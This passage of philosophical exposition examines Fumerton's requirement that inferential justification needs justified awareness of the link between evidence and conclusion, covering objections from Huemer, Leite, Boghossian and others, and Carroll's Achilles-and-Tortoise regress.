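Murphy's case also does only limited damage to foundationalism. If an unjustified belief can pass on justification in a chain of inferences, the regress argument fails as it stands, because its second step assumes that every premise must be justified. But a conduit needs some support to pass on. Murphy contrasts the busy man with Bob, who believes out of wishful thinking that his son is perfectly moral and infers from this that his son is innocent of a crime. Murphy counts Bob's conclusion as unjustified because no good reason supports it at any point in the chain. So a chain that contains conduits must still begin with something that justifies, which in the busy man's case is a memory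 and not a further belief.

### Being justified and showing that one is justified

Many critics of clause 2, including some foundationalists, say that it rests on a *level confusion*. Huemer is one of them. They distinguish being justified in believing P from being justified in believing *that one is justified* in believing P. To answer the friend who challenges her prediction, the palm reader has to defend the claim that her belief is justified, and for that she would certainly need a reason to think that life lines are evidence. But people are often justified in believing things without being able to show that they are. On this view, clause 2 is at best a condition on the higher-level belief, and Fumerton has mistaken it for a condition on the belief about Fred.

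Hasan and Fumerton reply that they are not confusing levels, because they mean clause 2 to apply to the belief about Fred. We can test this by removing the challenge from the story. Suppose the palm reader sees Fred's hand on a bus and concludes that he will die soon, and nobody ever asks her about it. Her belief is no better justified than in the original story. So our verdict does not depend on her failing to defend the prediction, although this does not yet explain what is wrong with the prediction.

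As a further reason to doubt the charge, Leite points out in *Believing One's Reasons Are Good* that a belief about what supports what is generally not a higher-level belief. The claim that a short life line makes an early death probable is about hands and deaths, not about anyone's beliefs or whether they are justified.

Leite supports a condition like clause 2 with an example. A man says that there are moles in his lawn because it is full of holes, hillocks and collapsed tunnels. Someone who knows nothing about gardening asks whether these are good reasons to think that a lawn has moles, and the man replies that he has no idea. Leite finds this conversation hard even to imagine. A person who offers a reason seems to commit himself to its being a good one. Critics will say that this is the same confusion, because the man is trying to defend his belief and the commitment may come from defending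 it.

His other example, which he takes from Carl Ginet, does not involve a challenge. Two people are having dinner, and one of them, on her way to the restroom, tells her friend to eat her chocolate terrine. The restaurant is so noisy that he doesn't hear her, but he eats it anyway. He had permission, but his action is still open to criticism because he had no idea that he had it. In the amended palm case, the connection likewise holds, but the person relying on it has no reason to think so.

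Leite's argument is about *responsible* belief, which he takes to be necessary for justified belief. Most reliabilists would deny this. They can accept what he says about the diner and still hold that a person who reasons reliably is justified, whatever she thinks of her reasons. Leite does not claim that every reasoner must meet his condition. He grants that very young children and most animals cannot, and says that different abilities make different kinds of justification possible. The level-confusion charge fails as a diagnosis, since a person can accept clause 2 without confusing the levels. Philosophers still dispute whether justification requires that much responsibility.

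### Misconditionalisation

Huemer also thinks that clause 2 is appealing because of a fallacy of *misconditionalisation*. The name suggests a mistake about what a claim is conditional on, which is easy to make about the palm line. To reconstruct the mistake, let E be the claim that Fred has a short life line, P the claim that he will die young, and C the claim that people with short life lines usually die young.

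1. E makes P probable only given C.
2. So a person who infers P from E must be justified in believing C.
3. So a person who infers P from E must be justified in believing that E makes P probable.

The argument fails at the step from 2 to 3. To say that E makes P probable given C is to say that E and C *together* make P probable, so C is part of the evidence. C is a claim about hands and deaths, which a researcher could check by keeping records. The claim that E and C together make P probable is instead about how the evidence bears on the conclusion. The palm case gives us a reason to demand justification for C, but not to demand a justified belief about what E and C jointly support. We miss the difference because people often say "short life lines make an early death probable" when they mean C.

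If this is the right way to understand the charge, Huemer is correct about the palm line. But this does not show that clause 2 is false, since there may be better examples.

Huemer has another argument against the principle, quoted in Leite's notes, that does not depend on examples. If someone is justified in believing P on the basis of E, then E must be an adequate basis for P. But according to the principle, she has no justification for P unless she also believes that E makes P probable. So E alone is not an adequate basis, and only E together with that further belief could be. Since this would be true of any E and any P, Huemer concludes that on Fumerton's principle nobody is justified in believing anything on the basis of anything.

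Leite replies that the argument uses "adequate" in two ways. E can be adequate in the sense that it supports P strongly enough, even if a person must meet other conditions to be justified in believing P. Similarly, a walker must be able to read a map to get home with it, but that doesn't make the map inadequate. This answers the argument as Huemer states it, but other critics argue that clause 2 starts an endless regress, and that objection needs a separate answer.

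### Huemer's rival principle

Huemer thinks a simpler requirement explains the examples, that the evidence must actually support the conclusion. The person does not have to believe that it does, or have any reason to. This requirement accounts for the original palm case, because the palm reader relies on a connection that does not exist.

The amended case, in which short life lines and early deaths really do go together, does not strictly contradict Huemer's principle, though it looks like a counterexample. The principle gives only a necessary condition, so a justified person may need to meet others too. But Huemer proposes it as a replacement for clause 2. If the palm reader meets Huemer's condition and is still unjustified, something else must explain why.

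Whether she meets it depends on what "makes probable" means. If it means that one thing is usually accompanied by another, then short life lines make early deaths probable in the amended case, and Huemer's principle does not explain the verdict. But it could mean that one claim supports another. The claim that Fred has a short life line supports the claim that he will die young only together with the correlation, which is a further fact about the world and not part of the palm reader's evidence. On this reading E fails to make P probable in both palm cases, and Huemer gets the right answer in both. He can treat the hemlock case the same way, since the claim that Fred swallowed hemlock does not support much without the claim that hemlock is poisonous.

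Fumerton cannot easily reject this reading, because he takes making probable to be a relation between propositions and needs it to be one. So the amended palm case, which was meant to show that a real connection is not enough, does not refute Huemer on Fumerton's preferred account of probability.

Other cases cause Huemer more trouble. In *In Defense of Rationalism about Abductive Inference*, Hasan imagines that a chip secretly implanted in a woman's brain makes her believe Q whenever she believes P. P does entail Q, or make it probable, but the connection is far too complex for her to grasp. We can add that she is justified in believing P. Her evidence is then complete, and it supports Q on any reading of "support". Yet Hasan thinks that her belief in Q is plainly unjustified, because as far as she can tell, she has no reason to infer Q from P. If he is right, the truth of the connection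 is not enough to justify her belief, and this time the critic cannot reply that she lacks a premise.

A belief may be justified by inference even if the premises don't actually support it. According to Moretti (2017), in *Inferential seemings and the problem of reflective awareness*, Huemer later discussed a skilled mathematician who carefully completes an apparent proof but doesn't notice a very subtle mistake, so her premises don't support her theorem. Since she has no reason to distrust the proof, it would be irrational for her not to believe the theorem, and Huemer counts her belief as justified. This conflicts with his 2002 principle but not with clause 2, which requires only that she be *justified* in believing that her premises support the theorem. She can be justified in believing that even though it is false.

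Chudnoff rejects the later verdict in *Inferential Seemings*. He holds that a person who follows a bad argument does base her belief on the support that the premises give, but gains no justification because they give none. A philosopher who agrees with him can keep Huemer's earlier condition, but will still need something more to explain what is wrong with the woman who has the chip.

### Arguments with unstated premises

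Fumerton himself warns against relying too heavily on examples like the palm line. In *The Epistemic Role of Testimony* he points out that people describe their evidence loosely and usually mention only the most interesting part, as the woman did when she cited her broken window. He thinks nearly all arguments in ordinary conversation are *enthymemes*, or arguments with an unstated premise.

Fumerton applies this to an astrologer who says that Susan will meet the love of her life because she was born in December and Jupiter is aligned with Mars. Fumerton says that not even an astrologer is crazy enough to think that this conclusion follows from those facts alone. The astrologer must also be assuming some correlation between the planets and people's love lives. We reject his prediction because he is not justified in believing in that correlation, so he fails to meet clause 1.

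The palm reader's argument, set out in full, is similar.

1. Fred has a short life line.
2. People with short life lines usually die young.
3. So Fred will probably die young.

The palm reader's step to the conclusion is fine. Her mistake is to rely on premise 2, which she has no reason to believe. She makes the same mistake in the amended case, where premise 2 is true but she is still not justified in believing it. The hemlock case repeats the case we began with. One person has a hunch that Fred has cancer and the other that hemlock kills people, and neither prediction is justified because each relies on an unjustified premise.

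Fumerton applies the point quite generally. When litmus paper turns red in a solution, chemists infer that the solution is acidic. He thinks it is clearer to say that they rely on a premise learned from experience, that the colour of the paper goes with the acidity of the solution, than on a special rule of inference. Similarly, a person who believes something because Jones told her relies on the premise that people like Jones, speaking in circumstances like these, are usually right, rather than on a special rule for testimony. Once the premises are complete, the reasoning is of some familiar kind, such as deduction or generalising from a sample.

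The things a person relies on in making an inference are not always naturally called premises. Moretti reports that Huemer distinguishes fully explicit inferences from those made against a background. Someone who knows that there is not both a tiger and a cow on the couch can infer that at least one of them is absent, without any other information about the world. If she comes home to find the couch in shreds and infers that the cat did it, she relies on much else that need not come to mind, such as that cats have sharp claws and that fabric does not shred itself.

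Christopher Hookway has used a similar distinction against Fumerton. Corbí (2000), in *The Principle of Inferential Justification, Scepticism, and Causal Beliefs*, reports Hookway's view that the principle is plausible in ordinary cases because there we pick out some striking piece of information against a background view of the world that we take for granted. Fumerton then applies the principle to whole classes of belief, such as all our beliefs about the past, where we can no longer take such a view for granted. Corbí notes that someone could reply that clause 1 requires us to be justified in the background view as well. That reply may be right, but it explains our verdicts in the ordinary cases by clause 1, so it doesn't support clause 2.

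### What evidence for clause 2 is left?

Fumerton responded to Huemer's criticism in his 2004 paper, *Epistemic Probability*. Danne (2020), in *Inferential Internalism and the Causal Status Effect*, notes that Fumerton limited the principle to "non-enthymematic and non-deductive reasoning", that is, to arguments in which every premise is stated and the premises support the conclusion without entailing it.

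This restriction excludes nearly all the examples that made the principle attractive. The palm reader, the astrologer and the woman who mentions hemlock all leave a premise unstated, as do most people who give reasons in everyday life. Danne's illustration is a poker player who holds an ace and a five and thinks she will probably win. He expressly sets aside whether her inference satisfies the restriction, and it is hard to see how it could unless we add the rules of poker and the state of the game to her premises.

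The exclusion of deductive reasoning is more puzzling. In *The Epistemic Role of Testimony*, Fumerton's main reason for keeping clause 2, after he has given up the palm line, is a deductive case. Someone knows E, which entails C, and infers C from E without realising that the entailment holds. Fumerton thinks it obvious that she is not justified in believing C on the basis of E. The principle as he words it in the 2004 paper, which Chudnoff quotes, also treats entailment as the upper limit of making probable. Perhaps he narrowed the principle because he needs it most for non-deductive inferences, which are the ones sceptics question. The unseen entailment is much better evidence for clause 2 than the palm line, because E is sufficient for C and so nobody can say that the person's premises are incomplete.

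If we keep the restriction, we need a similar case in which the premises support the conclusion without entailing it. Hasan's chip can provide one, because he allows that P may only make Q probable. Suppose a woman is justified in believing thousands of records, each giving the length of a person's life line and their age at death, and in believing that Fred has a short life line. Together these beliefs make it probable that Fred will die young, but the pattern in the records is so complicated that she could not follow the reasoning even if a statistician explained it to her. Whenever she believes these things, the chip makes her believe that Fred will die young. She is justified in believing every premise, and the premises support her conclusion, but she still seems no better off than someone guessing. Leite quotes a remark by Judith Jarvis Thomson that applies to her. If a man says "p,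 so q" without believing that p is a reason for q, then for all he knows it would be a stroke of luck if q were true.

So some of the evidence for clause 2 does not depend on a missing premise, but that evidence also fits a weaker condition. Murphy mentions someone who, whenever he has any belief about Mary, concludes that he has a meeting with her next week. Sometimes his premise will entail his conclusion, as when he believes that they are meeting next Wednesday. Murphy denies that the man is justified even then, because he does not reason competently. We could say the same of the woman with the chip. She can't tell good evidence from bad, and the chip would have worked just as well on records that supported nothing. Perhaps she is not justified because she lacks a skill, and a person with that skill would be justified even without any beliefs about what makes what probable.

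The boy who came home to the burgled house is a good test, since he drew a sensible conclusion without thinking about evidence or probability. If he would have drawn a different conclusion from different evidence, he has at least some of the skill that the woman with the chip lacks. Those who think this skill is enough will count him as justified, but clause 2 excludes him unless he can be justified in believing something he cannot yet think.

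Leite takes a position in between. He argues that taking something as a reason is ultimately a matter of having certain abilities, such as recognising what a consideration counts for or against, and that mental representations could not replace them. But he also thinks that people who had these abilities and never formed a conscious belief about their reasons could not criticise their own thinking or answer for what they believe. Fumerton puts the requirement more loosely in his 2022 book. He says that some foundationalists ask for "some sort of access" to the fact that E makes P probable, and leaves open for the moment whether this has to be a belief.

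A defender of clause 2 who requires more than skill has to explain what the justified belief about support adds. The belief cannot supply a missing premise, because the woman with the chip already had all her premises.

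## Achilles and the Tortoise: does the requirement lead to an endless regress?

If a person has to grasp the link between her evidence and her conclusion, she may be tempted to treat that link as further evidence. In Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, someone keeps adding links in this way and never reaches his conclusion.

Achilles has just caught up with the Tortoise, although the ancient Greek philosopher Zeno famously argued that he never could. The Tortoise then offers him another kind of race, a piece of reasoning from Euclid's geometry that most people think they can finish in two or three steps.

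- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: These two sides are equal to each other.

They agree that Z follows from A and B. Someone might still refuse to accept Z because he doubts A or B. But he might also accept A and B and doubt a further claim:

- C: If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat it as a reader who accepts A and B but not C, and to force it by logic to accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept C. The Tortoise agrees, provided that he first writes C in his notebook under the others. Achilles now says that anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z. But that is another claim of the same kind, and the Tortoise has not accepted it yet:

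- D: If A, B and C are true, Z must be true.

Once Achilles has written D down, the Tortoise accepts it too, and asks about the next one:

- E: If A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true.

(This E is just the next letter, not the E that stands for evidence.) Some months later, Carroll's narrator finds Achilles still writing. The Tortoise thinks they have reached step one thousand and one, with several million to go.

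### Why the extra premise does not help

C is true, and Achilles is right to want the Tortoise to accept it. His mistake is to treat C as a premise he needs to derive Z. C amounts to the claim that A and B are enough for Z. When he adds C to A and B, he creates a different argument, and the claim that its three premises are enough for Z is a further claim, D. If A and B could not support Z without C, then A, B and C could not support it without D, and so on for every premise he adds.

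A and B were already sufficient premises for Z. C corresponds to a *rule of inference* that permits the step from A and B to Z, and a person can follow this rule without adding it to her premises. She still has to draw the inference herself, however many premises she adds.

Clause 2 of the Principle of Inferential Justification sounds rather like the Tortoise's demand. Fumerton thinks that to be justified in believing P on the basis of E, someone must be justified in believing both E and that E makes P probable. We can ask where she gets her justification for the second belief and what that belief adds once she has it. Both questions threaten a regress, and answering one may not help answer the other.

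### Where does her justification for the link come from?

Consider the woman with the burgled house again. Her evidence E is the state of the house together with her background knowledge, and her conclusion P is that a thief broke in. By clause 2 she needs justification for believing that E makes P probable. Suppose that all justification is inferential, so she has to infer this from something else. She might infer it from F, the fact that a police manual lists such signs as evidence of burglary. But clause 2 applies to this inference too, so she must be justified in believing that F bears on the question. She might infer that from G, the manual's record in solved cases, and then she needs a link between G and what she infers from it. She therefore needs justification for each of these claims:

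1. E makes P probable.
2. F makes it probable that E makes P probable.
3. G makes it probable that F makes it probable that E makes P probable.

The list has no end, and every claim on it begins an endless chain of its own. To use F or G, she must be justified in believing it, so she has to infer it from something else, and that from something else again. Hasan and Fumerton conclude in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that without foundations she would have to complete "an infinite number of infinitely long chains of reasoning". The original regress argument relies only on clause 1 and produces just one such chain.

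Dispositional beliefs weakened the original argument, because a person may hold infinitely many of them without thinking through any of them. They help much less against this one, because few people have a belief like the third claim on the list, even dispositionally, and it is doubtful that anyone has one like the tenth.

A foundational belief in E would end the chain that starts from E, but not the others. To end those, the woman needs noninferential justification for some claim on the list. If she has it for the first claim, she doesn't need F or G, because clause 2 applies only to inferences. So anyone who accepts Fumerton's principle and wants to avoid scepticism must accept an unusual kind of foundation. Besides her pains and how things look to her, the woman has to know without inference, in at least some cases, that one thing makes another probable.

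### What does the belief about the link do?

Even if she does know this without inference, the Tortoise's problem remains. Töndury (2007) observes in *The Justification of Deductive Inference and the Rationality of Believing* that the most important difficulty for the requirement does not depend on where the belief about the link gets its justification. Töndury therefore concentrates on deduction, where it is easy to grant that people know some links without inference, and argues against the requirement even there.

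James Van Cleve raised this difficulty in 1984, in a passage that Leite quotes. Suppose a man is justified in believing E, E entails P, and he infers P. If he must also be justified in believing that E entails P, Van Cleve asks, must he not also be justified in believing that if E is true and E entails P, then P is true? That would start Carroll's series. To avoid it, Van Cleve says, we must allow that in some cases the relation between premise and conclusion passes on justification simply by existing, whether or not the person has a justified belief about it.

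The argument has a gap. Clause 2 requires a belief about how E bears on P, but not a belief about how E *and that belief* bear on P, so the critic needs an extra assumption to start the regress. Leite suggests it might be that a belief about the link can help to justify P only as a premise from which the person infers P. On that assumption the regress follows, because clause 2 would then apply to the enlarged set of premises.

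Paul Boghossian argues for something close to this assumption in the symposium *Blind Reasoning* (Boghossian and Williamson 2003). He is not hostile to the thought behind clause 2, as one of his examples shows. Someone picks three positive whole numbers x, y and z, and a whole number n greater than 2, and infers at once that xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem shows that this inference can never lead from a truth to a falsehood. But someone who makes it without having heard of the proof or done the sum has no justification for her conclusion. Like Hasan's woman with the chip in her brain, she relies on a perfect connection that she does not see.

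Boghossian therefore considers the view that a person must be able to know, by reflection alone, that her premises give her good reason for her conclusion. He tests it on an ordinary inference:

1. If today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall today.
2. Today is the 20th.
3. So Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall today.

This is *modus ponens*, the form of inference that goes from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B". The concert-goer might know that it is a good inference through an insight into modus ponens in general. To apply that insight here, she has to reason that all inferences of this form are valid, that this one is of this form, and that this one is therefore valid. But that reasoning itself uses modus ponens, so she already needs the ability we were trying to explain.

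She might instead have an insight into this particular inference, but Boghossian thinks she would still need a further argument to use it. She would reason that the inference is valid, that anyone who knows an inference to be valid and is justified in believing its premises is justified in drawing its conclusion, and that she is such a person. Only then could she conclude that she is justified in inferring 3. This argument also uses modus ponens. Leite points out that the circularity is a distraction, because if the belief about the link can help only through another inference, there will be a regress whatever form that inference takes.

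The British philosopher Crispin Wright described a way out of the regress without endorsing it. A defender of the requirement can say that when a person sees that a conclusion follows from premises she is justified in believing, she is justified in accepting it *directly*, much as seeing the sky justifies her in believing that it is blue. Boghossian agrees that this is the only way out but finds it hard to believe. When someone looks at dark clouds and says it will rain, everyone agrees that she relies on an inference, because the gap between what she sees and what she concludes is too large. He finds a similar gap between seeing that 3 must be true if 1 and 2 are, and believing "I am justified in believing 3".

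Much of this gap comes from the way he describes the conclusion. The concert-goer infers that Argerich is playing, which is not a claim about herself or her justification. From 1 and 2, and her insight that 3 must be true if they are, the step to 3 is very short. Clause 2 does not require her to have any belief about whether she is justified.

### Blind inference

Boghossian concludes that some basic inferences are "blind but justifying". A person can gain justification by making them even if she knows nothing, and could know nothing, about the rule she is following. "Blind" alludes to Wittgenstein's remark that when he obeys a rule, he obeys it blindly.

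Boghossian does not want to say that just any inference can be blind. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman holds something close to this, that people are justified in continuing with whatever beliefs and methods they start with until these conflict. Boghossian replies that we cannot tell what conflicts with what unless we already have some logic. He is also not satisfied with a bare list of acceptable inferences, because it would not explain why those particular inferences are on it.

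He bases his own explanation on what it takes to have a concept. Plausibly, nobody has the concept *if* without being disposed to reason by modus ponens. If so, a thinker could not have collected reasons for trusting modus ponens before she began using it, because without the concept she could not have had the thoughts those reasons concern. We therefore cannot blame her for reasoning without such reasons.

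This general principle has counterexamples. The logician Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk", whose rules let us infer "A tonk B" from any claim A, and B from "A tonk B". If these rules were acceptable simply because they define the word, anyone could infer anything from anything. Boghossian thinks nobody could really follow these rules, so nobody has such a concept. But he also imagines a theorist who introduces "aqua" as the name of some stuff that makes up water and is itself made of H₂O, with the rules that whatever is water is aqua and whatever is aqua is H₂O. Even if these rules never lead from truth to falsehood, inventing a word does not entitle anyone to infer that water is H₂O.

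Boghossian objects to "aqua" because nobody can have the concept without believing the theory. A physicist, by contrast, can understand "neutrino" while doubting that there are any neutrinos, because she need only accept that *if* anything fits the theory, neutrinos do. He calls a concept defective if it commits the people who use it to a theory when they could have had a cautious version like this. The concept *if* has no cautious version, since nobody could state one without using *if*. So a person who simply reasons by modus ponens is not being irresponsible.

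Paolo Casalegno challenged this account by imagining people who understand a logical word but cannot make the inference that supposedly comes with it. Boghossian replied in *Inferentialism and the Epistemology of Logic* (2012), but in *What is inference?*, from the same year, he wrote that a correct understanding of inference threatens to undermine the kind of concept-based account he had given. In *Reconsidering the Epistemology of Deductive-Inferential Validity* (2008), Demont objects that being justified in following a rule is worthless unless one can also be justified in claiming that the inference is valid.

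Two limits of the account seem more serious. One is that it explains only why the reasoner is blameless. A woman hypnotised into believing in a burglar is also blameless, but she has no reason to think there is one. If nobody can think without modus ponens, it would be silly to criticise people for using it, but this does not give them a reason to think their conclusions are true.

Boghossian's argument is also limited to deduction, and he leaves open how far his conclusions extend. His explanation is hard to apply to the burgled house. A person can have the concepts of a thief, a window and a footprint without being disposed to infer thieves from broken windows, and the same seems true of most inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones. So even if people are entitled to reason blindly by modus ponens, we still need to know what justifies the inferences that sceptics usually attack.

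### Leite's defence

Leite thinks that Van Cleve and Boghossian both overlook the lesson of Carroll's dialogue. Inferring P from E *because one recognises that E supports P* is different from inferring P from the pair "E" and "E supports P". Clause 2 applies to someone whose only premise is E. Her belief about the link is not a premise, so she does not need a further belief about how it and E together support P.

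He argues that everyone needs this distinction. A student doing a logic exercise uses some sentences as premises and certain rules to decide which steps to allow, and nobody confuses the two. A man might also adopt a policy of not inferring a certain conclusion until he has determined that his premises support it. The policy may be fussy, but it makes sense, even to someone who thinks clause 2 is false. The man could never carry it out if determining that the premises support the conclusion always added a new premise.

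We also observe the distinction in ordinary conversation. If someone offers E as a reason for P, we can ask whether E supports P, and why she thinks so. It would be bizarre to then ask whether E, together with the claim that E supports P, supports P. In non-deductive cases, the extra premise does not even produce the entailment Achilles hoped for. Litmus paper turning red can be excellent evidence that a solution is acidic even when it is not. So "the paper turned red, and that supports the solution's being acidic" still does not entail that the solution is acidic, however many such premises we add.

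The weak point is that Leite does not explain what distinguishes a premise from a belief about a link. He concedes that we cannot explain the difference causally, by saying that only the premise sustains the conclusion. A rational person who believes P solely because of E will give up P, or look for other support, if she gives up either E or the belief that E supports P. Huemer takes this to be fatal to the requirement. Leite replies that the examples make the difference plain enough, whatever underlies it. This seems a fair reply to the charge of incoherence, since a distinction can be real before anyone has analysed it.

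Leite also rejects Boghossian's question about how the belief about the link lets justification pass from premises to conclusion. The question suggests that justification moves from one belief to another and needs something to let it through. If being justified is instead a status that a person has when she meets certain conditions, then believing E with justification is one condition, believing with justification that E supports P is another, and neither has to transmit anything. Leite includes the second condition because a person who does not take her evidence to support her conclusion is, as far as she can tell, guessing.

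The discussion so far concerns the role of the belief about the link. Leite disagrees with Fumerton about where that belief's justification comes from. He says that clause 2 requires neither foundations nor *a priori* knowledge of links, that is, knowledge that doesn't rely on experience.

His examples are everyday beliefs. Someone believes that dropping a pencil is good evidence that it will fall. She has plenty of experience that supports this, but she did not infer it and does not hold it for any particular reason. Or she sees at a glance that this argument is valid: Xanthippe is a human being; if Xanthippe is a human being, she was born; so Xanthippe was born. If challenged, she might appeal to the general rule of modus ponens or use a truth table, but she has not yet based her belief on either.

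Clause 2, as Leite understands it, applies only when a person bases a belief on particular reasons. It does not apply to these beliefs, so the list of claims about E, F and G does not begin. But the beliefs need not be foundational, since it may still be true that she would not be justified in holding them if she lacked the background beliefs that favour them. Leite rejects an assumption foundationalists tend to make, that if a person does not base a belief on others, its justification does not depend on theirs.

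He is right that it does not follow, but this may not help Fumerton. Leite asks which reasons a person has *made* her own, while Fumerton is mostly concerned with the reasons she *has*. If her beliefs about falling objects justify the belief about the pencil, they must support it whether or not she has ever based it on them. By Fumerton's definition, which Leite quotes, a belief's justification is inferential if it consists in having at least one other belief. So the belief about the pencil may well be inferential in Fumerton's sense, and clause 2 then requires her to be justified in thinking that her other beliefs support it. Leite can reply that justification belongs to clusters of beliefs and has no starting point. This position is consistent, but it is close to coherentism and faces the same worry, that a cluster of beliefs might be coherent yet unconnected to the truth.

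Near the end of his paper, Leite concedes that a person's recognition that E supports P would do her no good if it were just another representation in her mind, because she would need a further representation that the first was relevant, and so on. He concludes that she needs abilities to respond to reasons, which do not consist of representations. In effect, Carroll's regress has come back inside Leite's own defence. Keeping C off the list of premises stops the Tortoise from demanding D, but does not by itself explain how believing C leads anyone to conclude Z.

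### Fumerton's two answers

Fumerton replies to his critics in *What the Internalist Should Say to the Tortoise* (2015). He says he has defended clause 2 as a condition on *idealized* inferential justification, and adds that the Tortoise's argument may also be a problem for demanding internalist accounts of foundational beliefs. He offers two possible answers.

In the *belief answer*, he keeps clause 2. The person must be justified in believing that E makes P probable, but she never uses this belief as a premise. Some links can also be known a priori, so she does not have to infer every link from something else. The answer thus deals with both regresses. It treats premises much as Leite does, but it relies on a priori knowledge, which Leite hoped to do without. It is also hard to say whether anyone can know a priori what makes a burglary probable.

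The belief answer leaves the role of the belief rather unclear. Suppose the woman knows without inference that E makes P probable. On Fumerton's account of foundational beliefs, she is then acquainted with that fact, besides believing it. If this acquaintance distinguishes her from someone with a chip in her brain, the belief may add nothing except another premise to the Tortoise's regress.

In the *awareness answer*, Fumerton requires the person to be aware of the link, but not to have a justified belief that it holds. Danne similarly describes Fumerton's general view as one on which people "see" by acquaintance that one proposition makes another probable. Awareness in this sense is not a judgment, so it is neither true nor false and does not need justification. The woman therefore does not need F and G. Because a premise is a claim and awareness is not, Achilles cannot add her awareness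 to the premises in his notebook.

Taylor (2015), in *Is justification easy or impossible?*, defends the same strategy for sources of belief in general. If we must have a justified belief in a source's credentials before we use it, we face a regress. If we need no awareness of its credentials at all, we can use the source to build a case for its own reliability, which looks like cheating. Taylor takes a middle position and requires direct acquaintance with the source's legitimacy, which stops the regress without permitting the cheating.

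In *Comments on "What the Internalist Should Say to the Tortoise"* (2015), Sarah Wright argues that the awareness answer is the better of Fumerton's two.

The awareness answer leaves room for doubt, because someone might be aware that A and B guarantee Z and still wonder whether to rely on what she seems to see. If she first had to prove that her awareness was reliable, she would face Achilles' regress again. An obvious reply is that she can proceed out of *self-trust*, relying on her own faculties without first needing evidence that they are reliable.

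But self-trust can do little to justify an inference. Palm readers trust themselves too, and presumably so does the woman with the chip. If trust justified an inference, it would justify theirs. More plausibly, a person needs self-trust in order to *use* a justification that her awareness gives her. Her self-trust should not have to be justified by an inference, because the regress would start again. Self-trust without prior justification is much like Boghossian's blind inference, although a person who trusts her awareness of a link is at least aware of something.

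Some opponents think awareness works no better than belief. *Reasoning without regress* rejects both the proposal that a reasoner must believe her premises support her conclusion and the proposal that she must "take" them to do so, where taking is not a kind of belief. It concludes that there is a strong initial case for allowing inference to be blind.

The Tortoise could accept A and B, be aware that they guarantee Z, and still decline to accept Z. No condition on justification will prevent this. But Fumerton is asking what reasons a person has, and the Tortoise has all the reason it needs to accept Z, even though it fails to use that justification. A defender of the belief answer can give the same reply, so Carroll's regress does not decide between the two answers. The case for awareness comes from the list of claims about E, F and G, because a belief about a link, unlike awareness of it,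 has to get its justification from somewhere.

The awareness answer therefore stops both regresses more cleanly, but it has drawbacks. Fumerton has to give up the version of clause 2 that he had defended for twenty years. He also has to explain, in answer to Sellars, how an awareness that involves no judgment can give anyone a reason. And since acquaintance is a real relation, nobody can be acquainted with a link that does not exist. Huemer's careful mathematician, whose proof contains a subtle mistake, is not aware that her premises support her theorem, because they don't. On the belief answer, she might still be justified in thinking that they do, perhaps because her proofs have nearly always been correct, as long as she can see how that record bears on this proof. On the awareness answer, Fumerton would have to say, using the distinction from his 2022 book, that her justification falls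 short of the ideal.

But awareness may be less demanding in another respect. If it does not require concepts, as Taylor suggests, the boy in the burgled house could have it without ever having thought about probability. It is much harder to say how many people have it, and for how many inferences. Anyone who understands A and B is plausibly aware that Z follows from them, but it is far less obvious that the boy's mother, looking at her broken window, is aware of a relation that makes a thief probable.

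## A proof followed and a proof not followed: what it is to see that a conclusion follows

Clara and Hugo are looking at a photograph of a dinner party. They recognise three of the guests and know four things about them:

1. Paul is looking at Linda.
2. Linda is looking at Peter.
3. Paul is married.
4. Peter is not married.

Someone has added the caption "A married person is looking at an unmarried person." Neither Clara nor Hugo knows whether Linda is married, and many people think at first that the four facts don't settle whether the caption is true. But Clara sees that it must be. Linda is either married or not. If she is, she is a married person looking at Peter, who isn't. If she isn't, Paul is a married person looking at her. Hugo doesn't see this, but he reads the caption with the four facts in mind and comes to believe it too.

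They accept the same premises with the same justification, and the premises entail the conclusion. Whether Hugo's belief is justified depends partly on how he came to hold it. If he trusts whoever wrote the caption, he may have a good reason to believe the conclusion, but that reason is partly the writer's word. Chudnoff, who discusses a similar pair of cases, says that someone who goes along with an argument without seeing how the conclusion follows takes out "an additional epistemic loan". If Hugo trusts nobody, and the four facts merely cause him to believe the conclusion, then he, like the woman with the chip in her brain, seems to have no justification for it.

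Hugo may already have a propositional justification from the premises that he isn't using, since he could work the puzzle out in a minute if he tried. But Fumerton's own example, quoted in Graf's *Epistemic Justification and Higher-Order Requirements* (2025), is of an entailment far too complicated for the person to understand, so that person has no justification within reach. Chris Tucker calls the two people in Fumerton's contrast Seer and Non-Seer. Philosophers disagree about what Seer has that Non-Seer lacks.

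### What inferring is and what justifies it

One answer is that Hugo has not made an inference at all. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian proposes the Taking Condition, which says that to infer, a person must take her premises to support her conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. One of his examples is a highly strung man who, whenever he thinks that he is having so much fun, finds himself thinking that there is so much suffering in the world. The content of the first thought causes the second, but the second doesn't seem to him to follow from the first, so according to Boghossian he hasn't inferred anything.

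The Taking Condition sounds much like Fumerton's principle, but it is about what inferring *is*, while the Principle of Inferential Justification is about what *justifies* a conclusion. A person can meet either without meeting the other. A palm reader who takes a short life line to support an early death, and draws her conclusion for that reason, has made an inference but has no justification. Clara might be justified in believing the four premises and in believing that they support the caption, but be interrupted before she draws any conclusion. She would then have Fumerton's kind of justification without having inferred anything. So if the four facts merely put the belief into Hugo's head, Boghossian will say that he made no inference, while Fumerton can allow that he made one but got no justification from it.

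The argument for the Taking Condition is that inferring is something people do. Boghossian (2018) calls this an agential conception of inference in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*. Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, supports it by noting that we criticise people for hasty or biased inferences. By contrast, when someone misreads the emotion on another person's face, we treat the mistake more like an optical illusion, because the observer has no view of the evidence they were responding to.

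Critics reject the condition for different reasons. Crispin Wright (2012), replying to Boghossian, thinks we should drop it because it leads to a vicious regress. On his view, to infer a conclusion is simply to accept it for the reason the premises provide. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot plausibly explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we have by inference, though he does not claim that it is incoherent.

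Fumerton does not need the Taking Condition. Even if people often infer things without taking their premises to support anything, those inferences could still give them no justification, or only a poorer kind. But he and Boghossian both need an account of the state Clara is in.

### A belief that the conclusion follows

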